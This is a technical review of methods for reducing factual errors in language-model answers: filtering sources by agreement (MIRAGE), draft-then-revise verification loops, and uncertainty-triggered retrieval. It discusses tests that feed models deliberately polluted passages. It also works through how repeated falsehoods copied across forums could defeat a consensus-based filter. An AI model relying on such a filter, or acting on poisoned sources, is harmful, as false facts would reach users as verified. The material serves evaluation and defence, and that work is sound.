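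A program can often replace the model when the facts to extract are numbers. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a Taiwanese hospital system that used a model to extract patients' vital signs for handover notes. The model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. Stricter prompts and mandatory nurse checks didn't reduce the risk enough for the developers, so they stopped using the model for this step and displayed the recorded values directly. They found the model more reliable at picking out important findings from written reports.

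### When the sources are false

An extraction step can also be used to filter out bad sources. In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare the retrieved passages with one another before the model writes anything. They reason that independent sources usually agree on true claims, while false claims tend to conflict with other sources.

MIRAGE starts with the 20 passages that best match the question and treats each sentence as a claim. It pairs up claims from different passages if at least 62% of the words in the shorter one also appear in the other. An NLI model then estimates the probability that one claim entails or contradicts the other, which gives each pair two weights:

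Support = max(0, 2 × P(entailment) − 1)

Contradiction = P(contradiction)

The result is a graph in which the claims are points and the links show agreement or conflict. For up to eight claims, MIRAGE runs an extra search with words such as "myth", "false" and "correction" to find passages that dispute them.

Each claim c then receives a score:

s(c) = ln(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × relevance

Here n is the number of other claims that support the one being scored. Trust depends on the type of website and ranges from 0.2 for forums to 0.9 for Wikipedia. Relevance reflects how well the passage matches the question. Agreement between sources counts for more than reputation, because the first supporting claim adds 0.69 to the score, while the largest possible difference in trust adds only 0.35.

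Next, MIRAGE prunes the graph to maximize the sum of the claims' scores plus support weights minus contradiction weights. It removes one claim at a time as long as the total improves. Finally, a gate checks that the remaining claims come from at least two websites and that no more than 98% of the links between them are contradictions. If the claims pass, the writing model receives them as a numbered list, with instructions to cite them and add no unverified facts. Otherwise, it receives none of the retrieved material and answers from memory.

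To test the system, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite passages so that they stayed on topic but contained at least one false statement, such as moving the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva. They measured factuality with VeriScore on four sets of questions that require long answers. The table gives the average scores for two of the five models they tested:

| Retrieved passages | GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG | GPT-4o-mini, MIRAGE | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary RAG | Llama-3.1-8B, MIRAGE |
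|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85.3 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 76.4 |
| Half polluted | 53.9 | 83.4 | 41.7 | 71.9 |
| All polluted | 39.9 | 78.0 | 25.1 | 70.3 |

Without any retrieval, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.9 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.6. Using polluted sources was therefore far worse than using none. Eletter and colleagues also tested ten other methods with GPT-4o-mini, including FLARE and DRAGIN, which retrieve facts during writing. When half or all of the passages were polluted, all ten scored lower than the model answering from memory on all four sets of questions.

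With clean sources, MIRAGE added little for the stronger models. GPT-4o-mini gained 2.2 points and GPT-5-mini gained 0.9, though GPT-5-mini's scores fell slightly on two of the four sets. Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.7 points, so a weaker writing model may benefit more from a short list of claims. But the gate blocked about 13% of the questions with clean sources, so some of these answers didn't come from a list.

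When all the passages were polluted, the gate blocked every question, so the score of 78.0 came from GPT-4o-mini's memory, not from extracted claims. It is slightly above the 75.9 for answers without retrieval because the prompt for blocked questions also includes instructions to acknowledge uncertainty and avoid speculation. With half the passages polluted, the gate blocked 51% of the questions, so a large part of that recovery also came from rejecting the sources.

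Rejecting the sources works only if the model can answer without them. With every passage polluted, MIRAGE with GPT-4o-mini scored 88.9 on LongFact's general questions, almost as high as ordinary RAG with clean passages (89.8). On biographies, the scores were 61.9 and 84.5. A company asking about its internal documents would gain even less, because they probably weren't in the model's training data.

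It is also unclear what the gate was detecting. When all passages were polluted, removing the two-website requirement lowered the average score from 78.0 to 57.3, while removing the contradiction test lowered it only to 74.2. This is strange because the polluted passages were rewritten versions of the clean ones and should have come from just as many websites.

The gate may have rejected the rewritten passages because they lacked web addresses rather than because their content was false. The rewriting prompt forbade URLs, and MIRAGE labels every passage without an address as coming from the same "unknown" website. This explanation would not hold if the researchers stored the addresses separately. Testing false passages that kept their addresses would settle the question.

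The other main weakness is in handling falsehoods that several sources repeat. Eletter and colleagues altered each passage separately, so their false statements often disagreed, but real websites copy from each other. Suppose five forums say that Brekke joined the roads authority in 1959, while a government site and a newspaper correctly say 1956. If all seven passages are equally relevant, each forum's claim scores ln 5 + 0.1 + 0.3, or about 2.0, because four others support it. The government site's claim scores ln 2 + 0.4 + 0.3, or about 1.4.

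Pruning makes this worse. Each correct claim conflicts with five others and agrees with only one, so removing the correct claims improves the total. The five false claims then pass the gate because they come from different websites and no longer contradict anything in the set. The writing model would receive 1959 as a verified fact with five sources. Counting sites that copy from one another as a single source would reduce this risk, but the pipeline would first have to work out which sites copied from which.

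## Drafting first, then checking and revising

In a draft-then-revise pipeline, the model writes the whole answer first, and a later step changes only the claims that fail a check. This avoids a problem with writing from a list of facts, which loses whatever the list leaves out. However, the revision may spoil sentences that were correct.

A reviser, often the model that wrote the draft, rewrites the claims that the verifier refutes. The pipeline then splits the new version into claims and checks them again. It repeats this process until the verifier refutes nothing or it reaches a set number of rounds.

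Each new check has to cover the whole text. If the reviser corrects only the year Hanne Brekke joined the roads authority, the length of service given in the text will still be wrong, and a pipeline that rechecks only the new date would miss that error.

### RARR: research, then a small edit

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this approach, which works on text from any model. Google's PaLM model generates questions that cover the claims in a passage, such as "When did Hanne Brekke join the roads authority?" A program searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant extract. PaLM then checks whether the passage and the extract imply the same answer to the question. If they don't, it identifies the words that need changing and rewrites the passage with as few other changes as possible. The program rejects any edit of more than 50 characters or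 more than half the length of the text.

Neutral questions help because a search for the claim itself tends to find pages that repeat it. When Gao and colleagues searched for the claim that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that repeated it. When they searched for "Which state produces the most peaches?" instead, they found a newer article that gave South Carolina as the answer.

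An editor could get perfect support by replacing the draft with a retrieved document, so Gao and colleagues also measured how much of the draft survived:

Preservation = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Lev(x, y) is the number of single-character changes needed to turn draft x into revision y. Changing 1959 to 1956 in a 200-character biography takes one change, so preservation is 0.995.

On PaLM's answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of its revisions kept the draft's intent. EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia, reached 48.3% but kept the intent in only 16% of its revisions, often because it cut the passage to one sentence. RARR's improvement was modest, partly because it tended to leave claims in place when it found no support for them.

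RARR also made two kinds of mistake that later systems still make. One draft correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed the network to MeTV. Another draft argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand. It worked through its original questions once and never wrote new ones for the revised text.

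### Chain-of-Verification: checking without seeing the draft

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) prompted Meta's Llama 65B to write a draft, write questions to check it, answer them without outside evidence, and then produce a final version. The key step is answering each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. When the prompt includes the draft, the model is likely to repeat details from it, such as dates.

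Checking a draft can work because models often answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. When Llama listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. Questions like "Where was she born?" worked better than ones like "Was she born in Boston?", apparently because models tend to confirm a claim stated in the question.

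The table shows the results for biographies. The last two columns are calculated by multiplying the averages, so they are approximate.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Separately, then compared with the draft | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

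The full method removed about half of the unsupported facts and lost only about 0.5 supported facts per biography. The comparison step, in which the model compares each answer with the draft and indicates whether they conflict, contributed the most.

Results were worse for lists. The most precise version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the drop in correct names relatively small, though it is more than a third of them.

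Later work is less encouraging about checking from memory. Huang cites tests on reasoning tasks in which a second attempt without outside feedback kept old errors or added new ones. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) also reports a negative result when a model revised its answers using only its own judgment, and attributes its full system's improvement to the outside check. Hiding the draft from the verifier still seems a good idea, but the verifier should have evidence to read.

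### FactCorrector: giving the reviser the evidence

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) gives the reviser structured feedback, because a reviser given only the verdict that a claim is wrong has to guess the right version. The system retrieves web pages for each claim and builds a graph linking claims to the passages that support or contradict them. Each claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, while passages from reliable sources can start at 99%. The system then combines the links into one probability per claim. A claim counts as true if its probability is above 50%, false if it is below 50%, and unverified if it is exactly 50%.

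The reviser receives the draft, the false claims, and every passage linked to them, each labeled as supporting or contradicting the claim. For "joined in 1959", it might receive the staff register, which contradicts the date, and a forum post that supports it. It also receives the unverified claims, which it should remove. The system keeps the new version only if its precision score is higher, and stops once the score reaches a target or no longer improves.

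Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the system on 200 answers from VELI5, a benchmark that mixes popular Reddit explanations with answers to which a model deliberately added errors. The table compares the system's precision with that of a much simpler method, in which the model rewrites the answer from memory.

| Model | Draft | FactCorrector | Rewrite from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
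| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Granite 4.0 small | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

FactCorrector gained 0.21 on average, but three of the four models got almost the same result when rewriting from memory, without any evidence. They may have seen similar Reddit threads in training. On biographies, though, rewriting from memory lowered gpt-oss-120b's precision from 0.56 to 0.33. On history questions, where most drafts were already accurate, FactCorrector gained one to three points with three models and lost two points with gpt-oss-120b.

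These scores probably overstate how well the system works. The same assessor finds the errors, chooses which revision to keep and measures the result, so its mistakes can count as improvements. The revisions were also longer. With Mixtral, the average VELI5 answer grew from 8 claims to 15. If an 8-claim answer had 70% precision, adding 7 true claims would raise its precision to 84% without correcting any errors.

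In a human check of 30 answers, the average answer had 2.3 claims labeled wrong or unverified and 4.4 labeled correct. The revisions fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but fully preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. They partly preserved another 9.2% and lost 27.7%, so the damage rate was at least 28%. That is roughly 1.6 errors fixed and 1.2 correct claims lost per answer. Precision hardly reflects this loss, because a missing true claim doesn't count as an error.

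In another test, the system received 100 true claims, each with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it. The system should have left all of them unchanged. As judged by a separate model, it preserved the meaning of 87 claims with Mixtral, 78 with Granite, 66 with gpt-oss-120b and 60 with Llama. A single misleading source can therefore make the reviser change a correct statement.

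The graph also requires many model calls, because the system compares every claim with every passage. An answer with 15 claims and three separate pages for each would have 45 pages, so comparing every claim with every page would take 675 calls per round. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a small model to correct answers in a single call. It improved VELI5 answers, which resembled its training data, but had little effect on biographies and made some history answers worse.

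### A cardiology pipeline, audited by hand

Most evaluations of these loops do not check the verifier's verdicts. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, however, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked every claim that their verifier refuted on the first pass. They used a design that Vladika and colleagues had applied to oncology.

The researchers wrote 160 questions about four guidelines published by the European Society of Cardiology between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 100 describe a patient based on published cases, and 60 ask for facts such as a treatment threshold. A practicing internist approved them all. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions not to hedge. The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into claims and compared each with five guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the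 refuted claims, for up to three rounds.

The researchers tested four ways of retrieving the passages. The first used large chunks, with each table kept whole. The second split the tables so that each recommendation was a separate chunk. The third and fourth also used these small chunks, but the third searched only the relevant guideline and the fourth searched only the relevant sections of it. They ran every question three times under each set-up, which gave 1,920 final answers.

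| Retrieval | Claims flagged | Real errors | Verifier precision | Distinct errors caught in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chunks | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 of 59 |
| Small chunks | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 of 59 |
| Small chunks, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 of 59 |
| Small chunks, right sections | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 of 59 |

Of the 606 flags, 284 marked real errors. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline and the verifier was wrong. Another 50 claims were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. These counts include repeats of the same claim across runs and set-ups. Counting each claim once leaves 160 claims, of which 59 (37%) were real errors.

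Searching only the relevant sections worked best, but the system was given those sections in advance because the researchers had written each question from them. In a hospital, the doctor would have to specify the sections or the system would have to identify them.

Two thirds of the distinct errors were small shifts in a number or in the strength of a recommendation, such as writing "is recommended" where the guideline says "should be considered". Only six of the 59 were citations to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the claim. The small size of most errors helps explain the false alarms, because a verifier that has to detect such small differences will sometimes report one that isn't there.

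A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These figures don't measure detection recall exactly. Each run apparently started with a new draft, so some of the errors it didn't catch may never have appeared in its answer. The 59 also exclude any errors that no run flagged.

### What the correction step did

Of the 59 distinct errors, 38 were properly corrected and 8 survived in a weaker form that was easier to defend. Another 6 were still unresolved after the last round, 4 turned into different errors, 1 stayed as it was, and 2 had mixed outcomes.

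The false alarms did more damage. The verifier wrongly refuted 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline, and the reviser turned 15 of them into errors. According to the published prompts, the reviser received the verifier's one-sentence reason but not the guideline passage, so it had little chance of catching the verifier's mistakes. Including the passage, as FactCorrector does, might have prevented some of these errors.

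The verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 49 were real errors and 27 were false alarms. The correction step had introduced 17 of the 49 errors. Another 26 were original errors that the loop had failed to fix, three came from differences between guideline versions, and three were new.

The number of harmful corrections may be higher. Elsewhere, Masimov and colleagues count 44 flagged instances in which correction did harm, far more than the 17 still flagged in the final answers. Some of the damaged claims may therefore have passed the last check.

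### Testing the tenfold reduction

In the study by Masimov and colleagues, the pipeline reduced hallucinated claims from 284 to 49, or about sixfold. They conclude that the reduction was roughly tenfold, from 284 errors to 32, but this compares 284 claims with 32 answers.

Both figures also leave out wrong claims that the verifier accepted. To estimate how many there were, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts and found five that were wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). At that rate, about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims would be wrong, with a range of 95 to 963.

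The paper's headline figure excludes these. The table adds them to both sides, on the assumption that an accepted error reaches the final answer unchanged. The reductions are calculated from the paper's figures, and the paper doesn't report them itself.

| Errors counted | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors only | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| With 95 accepted errors | 379 | 144 | 62% |
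| With 452 accepted errors | 736 | 501 | 32% |
| With 963 accepted errors | 1,247 | 1,012 | 19% |

The best estimate is therefore that the pipeline removed about a third of the errors, but the true figure could be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths. The assumption behind the table is reasonable for most answers, because the 606 flags affected at most 606 of the 1,920 answers and so at least two thirds were never rewritten. The estimate may be too high, because it ignores errors among claims the verifier called unverifiable and any damaged claims that passed the last check. It also rests on only five wrong claims and one doctor's judgment.

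The same figures imply that the verifier flagged about 39% of the wrong claims on the first pass. Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but 452 accepted errors could affect up to 24% of all final answers.

### When the loop stops

The cardiology loop converged in 85% to 95% of cases, meaning the verifier no longer refuted anything. The reviser may have fixed the error or made the claim too vague to refute, or the verifier may have missed the error on a later pass. A high convergence rate is therefore evidence that the reviser can produce text that the verifier doesn't refute, but only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

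More rounds of checking and revising can make the text worse. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) studies loops in which both the verifier and the reviser make mistakes, and finds that quality can rise at first and then decline. As fewer errors remain, a larger share of the verifier's flags are false alarms, and each one gives the reviser another chance to damage the text. The paper proposes stopping when another repair is no longer expected to improve the text, which requires estimating how often the verifier is wrong and how often the reviser does harm.

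A simpler safeguard is to limit the number of rounds and send claims still in dispute after the last one to a human reviewer. *VERGE* (Hooman et al., 2026) does this when extracting symptoms of colorectal cancer from clinical notes. Every corrected claim goes back to the verifier, even if its label stayed the same, because its evidence may have changed. A correction that says a symptom is present must quote the note.

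### Repeat runs and second verifiers

Repeat runs are cheap. In the cardiology experiment, one run of one question cost about 1.65 cents, so three runs cost about 5 cents. Model fees for the whole experiment were $51.82: $10.06 for writing the questions, $35.42 for running the pipeline and $6.34 for a second verifier. This total excludes the doctor's time and the hand audit.

The runs apparently used different drafts, so the study doesn't show how much a team would gain by checking one draft three times. Checking the same draft each time would be more useful, because an error found in another draft may not appear in the answer the reader gets. Combining the flags from several checks also adds together their false alarms. Under a stricter rule, a team would act only on claims that several checks flag. Of the distinct claims flagged under at least three of the four retrieval set-ups, 51% were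 real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. The stricter rule still caught 38 of the 59 errors.

A second verifier can filter the flags in a similar way. GPT-5.4 rechecked all 606 flagged claims and also flagged 383 of them, including 234 of the 284 real errors. If the pipeline had rewritten only the claims that both verifiers refuted, verifier precision would have risen from 47% to 61%, but the pipeline would have missed 50 of the real errors. At about 0.7 cents per judgment, rechecking only the flagged claims would add about 0.2 cents per answer.

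But GPT-5.4 also agreed with 113 of the 235 mistaken refutations. One reason may be that it read the same five passages as the first verifier. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) planted wrong figures in the evidence for financial questions. Checking against the evidence the writer had used caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking against the original passage caught 77%. A second verifier should therefore be a different model and also run its own search or use another source. GPT-5.4 had also written the cardiology answers, so it may have shared some of their errors.

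A program could do some of the checks without another model. Masimov and colleagues estimate that comparing the numbers and recommendation verbs in a claim with those in the guideline would have caught four of the five errors that the doctor found among accepted claims.

### Small edits and human review

Keeping edits small limits the harm when a checker wrongly flags a correct claim. When Gao and colleagues removed RARR's agreement check, so that the model edited the text for every piece of evidence, it made changes that the evidence didn't justify. One draft said that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. Given a general page about invasive species, the model changed the cause to ships' ballast water. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Verification Hurts* that, on financial questions, most of their method's improvement came from pointing the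 reviser to the exact evidence and limiting what it could change.

Edits should also happen in order, because one correction can change what the next check needs to examine. *FastDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) saves time by running up to two checks at once, but discards the later result and repeats that check if the earlier one changed the text. Together with other savings, such as reusing unchanged parts of the draft, this cut the average time to a final answer by 34% for short answers and 18% for long ones.

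Human review is most efficient where verifiers disagree. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 sampled claims that the first verifier had accepted, and the doctor found three of the 11 wrong. She also reviewed 89 of the undisputed claims and found two wrong. At those rates, a reviewer would read about four disputed claims to find one error, compared with about 45 undisputed ones. Li and colleagues report a similar arrangement at the bank BNY, where models independently analyze each financial statement and people resolve the disagreements.

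Reviewing only the claims on which the verifiers disagree would still miss most errors among accepted claims, because undisputed claims are so much more common. In the cardiology sample, disputed claims contain only about a third of the estimated errors. Finding those would require the second verifier to check every accepted claim, at about 5 cents per answer. A reviewer could read a random sample of undisputed claims to find some of the remaining errors and estimate how often both verifiers miss one.

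## Retrieving facts during writing when the model is unsure

Uncertainty-triggered retrieval is meant to stop the first error before other claims depend on it, whereas a draft-then-revise pipeline finds a false claim only after the model has finished the draft. In principle, searching only when the model is unsure also takes fewer searches than checking every claim.

### How far one wrong fact spreads

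Sadi and colleagues tested this idea most directly. They replaced the first wrong fact in 111 answers and found that a different wrong fact helped about as much as the correct one. The answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B, which had each answered 200 short factual questions. The researchers cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the replacement and had the model continue. Two annotators counted the later errors without knowing which version they were reading.

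Inserting the correct fact reduced later errors from 1.70 to 0.75 per answer. The continuations were about as long as before, so shorter text does not explain the drop. Of the 97 answers that the model continued in both versions, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations. A new fact may interrupt a chain of claims that depended on the old one, or the later claims may have been separate inventions that the model happened not to repeat once the text changed. The second seems plausible because they kept only answers in which the model had built at least one more claim on the wrong fact. More than nine in ten of these answers had a later error, so almost any change to the text would probably have lowered the error count.

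The models did not correct themselves in any of the 111 original answers, and they got only two right when asked the questions again from scratch. Checking from memory would therefore have been almost useless, and the system needed outside evidence. Nearly half of the answers still had an error after the correct fact, so a system also has to keep checking the sentences that follow a repair.

### From a doubtful word to a new sentence

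The 2025 tutorial *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses the term "dynamic RAG" for systems that search repeatedly while the model writes the answer. Typically, a trigger marks some text as doubtful, and the system turns that text into a search query. The system then adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model rewrites the sentence.

FLARE, an early version, comes from Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. The system searches once with the user's question to get the answer started. After that, the model writes each new sentence tentatively, without documents. FLARE then applies a simple rule:

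Keep the sentence if every token has a probability of at least θ. Otherwise, search and rewrite it.

At θ = 0 the system never searches, and at θ = 1 it searches for every sentence. Suppose the model tentatively writes "Brekke joined the roads authority in 1959", with these invented probabilities:

| Brekke | joined | the | roads | authority | in | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.35 |

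If θ is 0.3, every token passes, so the false year stays in the biography. If θ is 0.8, "joined" and "1959" both fail, so the system searches.

If the query contained the wrong year, the search might find pages that repeat the error. FLARE therefore removes from the query every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β. With β at 0.4, the query is "Brekke joined the roads authority in". Alternatively, a model writes a question that the doubtful words would answer, such as "When did Brekke join the roads authority?" The two methods worked about equally well.

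The search finds the staff register, and the model writes "Brekke joined the roads authority in 1956." FLARE does not check this second version, so it can still be wrong if the model misreads a passage or copies a false one.

A high threshold catches more errors, but it also triggers searches when the model is unsure only about wording. "Joined" may have a probability of only 0.62 because "entered" would fit just as well, and at θ = 0.8 it would trigger a search even if the year were right. The risk grows with sentence length. If 5% of tokens fall below the threshold only because of wording, independently of one another, a 20-token sentence has a 64% chance of triggering a needless search.

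Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with a GPT-3.5 model. On questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, the model answered 28.2% correctly without searching, 39.4% after one search and 51.0% with FLARE. Much of the gain came from what FLARE searched for rather than when it searched. A system that searched at every sentence answered 39.0% correctly when it used the previous sentence as its query, and 48.8% when it used a draft of the next sentence.

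Longer answers improved less. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose answers must cover several interpretations, FLARE scored 41.3% and a single search scored 40.0%. On ELI5, where questions call for in-depth explanations, neither FLARE nor a single search gave a significant gain over no retrieval.

*DRAGIN* (2024) changes the trigger so that it reacts less to unimportant words. It gives each token a score:

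Score = entropy × highest attention from any later token × s

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Attention measures how strongly a later token draws on an earlier one, and s is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. Suppose "joined" has an entropy of 1.0 and a highest attention from later tokens of 0.1, while "1959" has 1.1 and 0.6. Multiplying the three values gives scores of 0.10 and 0.66, so only the year passes a threshold of 0.5. DRAGIN stops there and builds its query from the earlier words that received the most attention at that point. In the DRAGIN paper's own tests, the method searched about 2.5 to 4.8 times per question, depending on the model and the dataset.

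### Errors the model is sure of

If the model had assigned probabilities of 0.90 to "joined" and 0.95 to "1959", FLARE would have kept the sentence at either threshold. The main weakness of uncertainty-triggered retrieval is that it misses confident errors like this one.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DRAGIN in which a model named the wrong director, Mario Camerini, in an answer about a film. DRAGIN's uncertainty score was low for the name but high for "II", which the model had copied from the question.

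Asking the model how confident it is can fail in the same way. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested three models on questions that require several facts and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The system accepted answers rated 70 or higher and otherwise supplied another batch of passages, up to three times. Mistral Small 4 was so confident on HotpotQA, one of the two question sets, that it triggered only 0.07 searches per question. It answered 42.1% of the questions correctly, hardly better than its 39.1% without search. With three searches for every question, it answered 83.0% correctly.

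One remedy is to recalibrate the ratings. If answers that Mistral rates at 90 are right 40% of the time, the system can treat 90 as 40. Chhikara did this using a separate set of questions. Mistral then made 2.44 searches per question, but it answered only 56% of the questions and got 46.3% of the total right. The correction was fitted to answers written without documents, and it became less accurate as evidence was added. After three batches of passages, the corrected ratings were less accurate than the raw ones for all three models.

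Chhikara points out the more basic problem that a model's confidence is an estimate of whether its current answer is right, but the decision to search depends on whether more evidence would improve that answer. If the document collection contains nothing about Brekke's early career, searching again won't help, however unsure the model is.

Token probabilities can be a poor guide to whether a claim in a long answer is true. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, collected 223 true and 223 false claims from answers by Llama-3-8B. They tried averaging token probability and entropy, looking at the least certain tokens in each claim, and using only the tokens in names and other entities. None of these methods distinguished true claims from false ones reliably better than guessing. Qin and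 colleagues explain that the probabilities also reflect word choice. A model can be sure of a fact and still have several ways of putting it.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, got a less discouraging result. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen invented entity gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen real one. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, entropy reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

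The two studies used different models, and Qin and colleagues scored whole claims that a model had extracted from the answers, while Obeso and colleagues scored names, dates and citations in the original text. FLARE also works on the original text, so 0.71 is probably the fairer estimate of its signal's quality. Entropy did much better on short trivia answers, at 0.84. Many tests of triggered retrieval use questions with short answers, so they may overstate how well the trigger would work in a long report.

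### Better signals than token probability

Qin and colleagues, again using Llama-3-8B, found that trained detectors judged LongFact claims more accurately than the model did when asked whether each claim was true. Asking the model gave a balanced accuracy of 69.9%. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, reached 74.4%, and fine-tuning the model to judge claims reached 76.1%. Their own method, RATE-FT, which also trains the model to explain its verdicts and answer questions about the facts in each claim, reached 79.6%.

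They then sent the claims the detector was unsure about to outside tools. This raised balanced accuracy to 85.0%, but the calculation counts every claim sent to the tools as correctly judged. Real searches make mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. The detector's confident mistakes would still go unchecked.

These detectors judge complete claims, so the system has to wait for a sentence to end and then split it. Obeso and colleagues built probes that work on each token as the model writes it:

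p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a list of numbers describing the model's internal state at that token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the training data by searching the web and labeling the names, dates and citations in thousands of answers. The simple probe adds almost no delay because it uses calculations the model makes anyway. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B on long answers.

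| Signal | AUC | Invented entities caught when 10% of real ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

In an answer with 100 entities, 10 of them invented, each of the three signals would cause about nine needless searches at these settings. Entropy would catch three of the invented entities, and the best probe would catch seven.

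That makes the probe look like a good trigger for retrieval, because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary search. Obeso and colleagues used it to stop the model from answering, so a false alarm blocked a correct answer. They did not test it with retrieval. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

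The probe also can't reliably detect false relations between real entities, as Obeso and colleagues acknowledge. If a biography credits the Sundal bridge to a real engineer who had nothing to do with it, the probe may flag nothing because both names are real.

QuCo-RAG, built by Min, Zhang and colleagues, decides when to retrieve information by counting words in training data rather than by relying on the model's confidence. It uses the 4 trillion tokens behind OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. Before writing, it looks up how often the names in the question occur, and retrieves information if the average count is below 1,000. After each sentence, a small model extracts pairs of related entities. If the two entities in a pair never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the data, the system retrieves information and the model rewrites the sentence.

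This can catch a confident error, because the count doesn't depend on how sure the model is. But finding two entities together doesn't show that the claim about them is true. If one page mentions Brekke and also describes a ferry service that opened in 1959, the false joining date would pass the check. The check also flags true claims when the data uses another form of a name or predates the event, but the unnecessary search this triggers is usually harmless.

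### Searching never, always or selectively

Min, Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches by having the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 write long answers to ASQA questions. The score combines GPT-4o's judgment of correctness and word overlap with reference answers.

| When the system searches | Score | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16.9 | 0 |
| Once, before writing | 21.8 | 1.00 |
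| After every sentence | 20.9 | 11.15 |
| FLARE | 18.7 | 4.53 |
| DRAGIN | 15.3 | 3.62 |
| QuCo-RAG | 23.3 | 1.72 |

A single search at the start beat FLARE, DRAGIN and searching after every sentence, and only QuCo-RAG did better, by 1.5 points. The QuCo-RAG paper ran the competing systems itself, and other models might produce a different ranking. Still, the table is a reason not to assume that a more elaborate schedule improves on one good initial search.

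Chhikara's results seem to suggest the opposite. For all three models, searching three times for every question gave the highest accuracy. The table shows results on HotpotQA, with the number of searches per question in brackets. The last column uses the models' raw confidence ratings.

| Model | Never | Always once | Always three times | When confidence is below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 39.1% | 66.6% | 83.0% | 42.1% (0.07) |
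| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.6% | 78.2% | 89.3% | 70.7% (0.44) |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.8% | 71.1% | 87.5% | 60.9% (0.42) |

The source of the evidence probably explains the disagreement. Chhikara prepared the passages in advance, mixing the ones needed for the answer with irrelevant ones, so more searching uncovered more of the answer. Across all the tests, an extra batch of passages turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and did the reverse 3.6% of the time. A live search isn't guaranteed to find the needed passages, and repeated searches may mostly add distractions. When Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE, accuracy on one set of questions stopped rising once more than 60% of sentences triggered a search, and on another it fell once more than half did.

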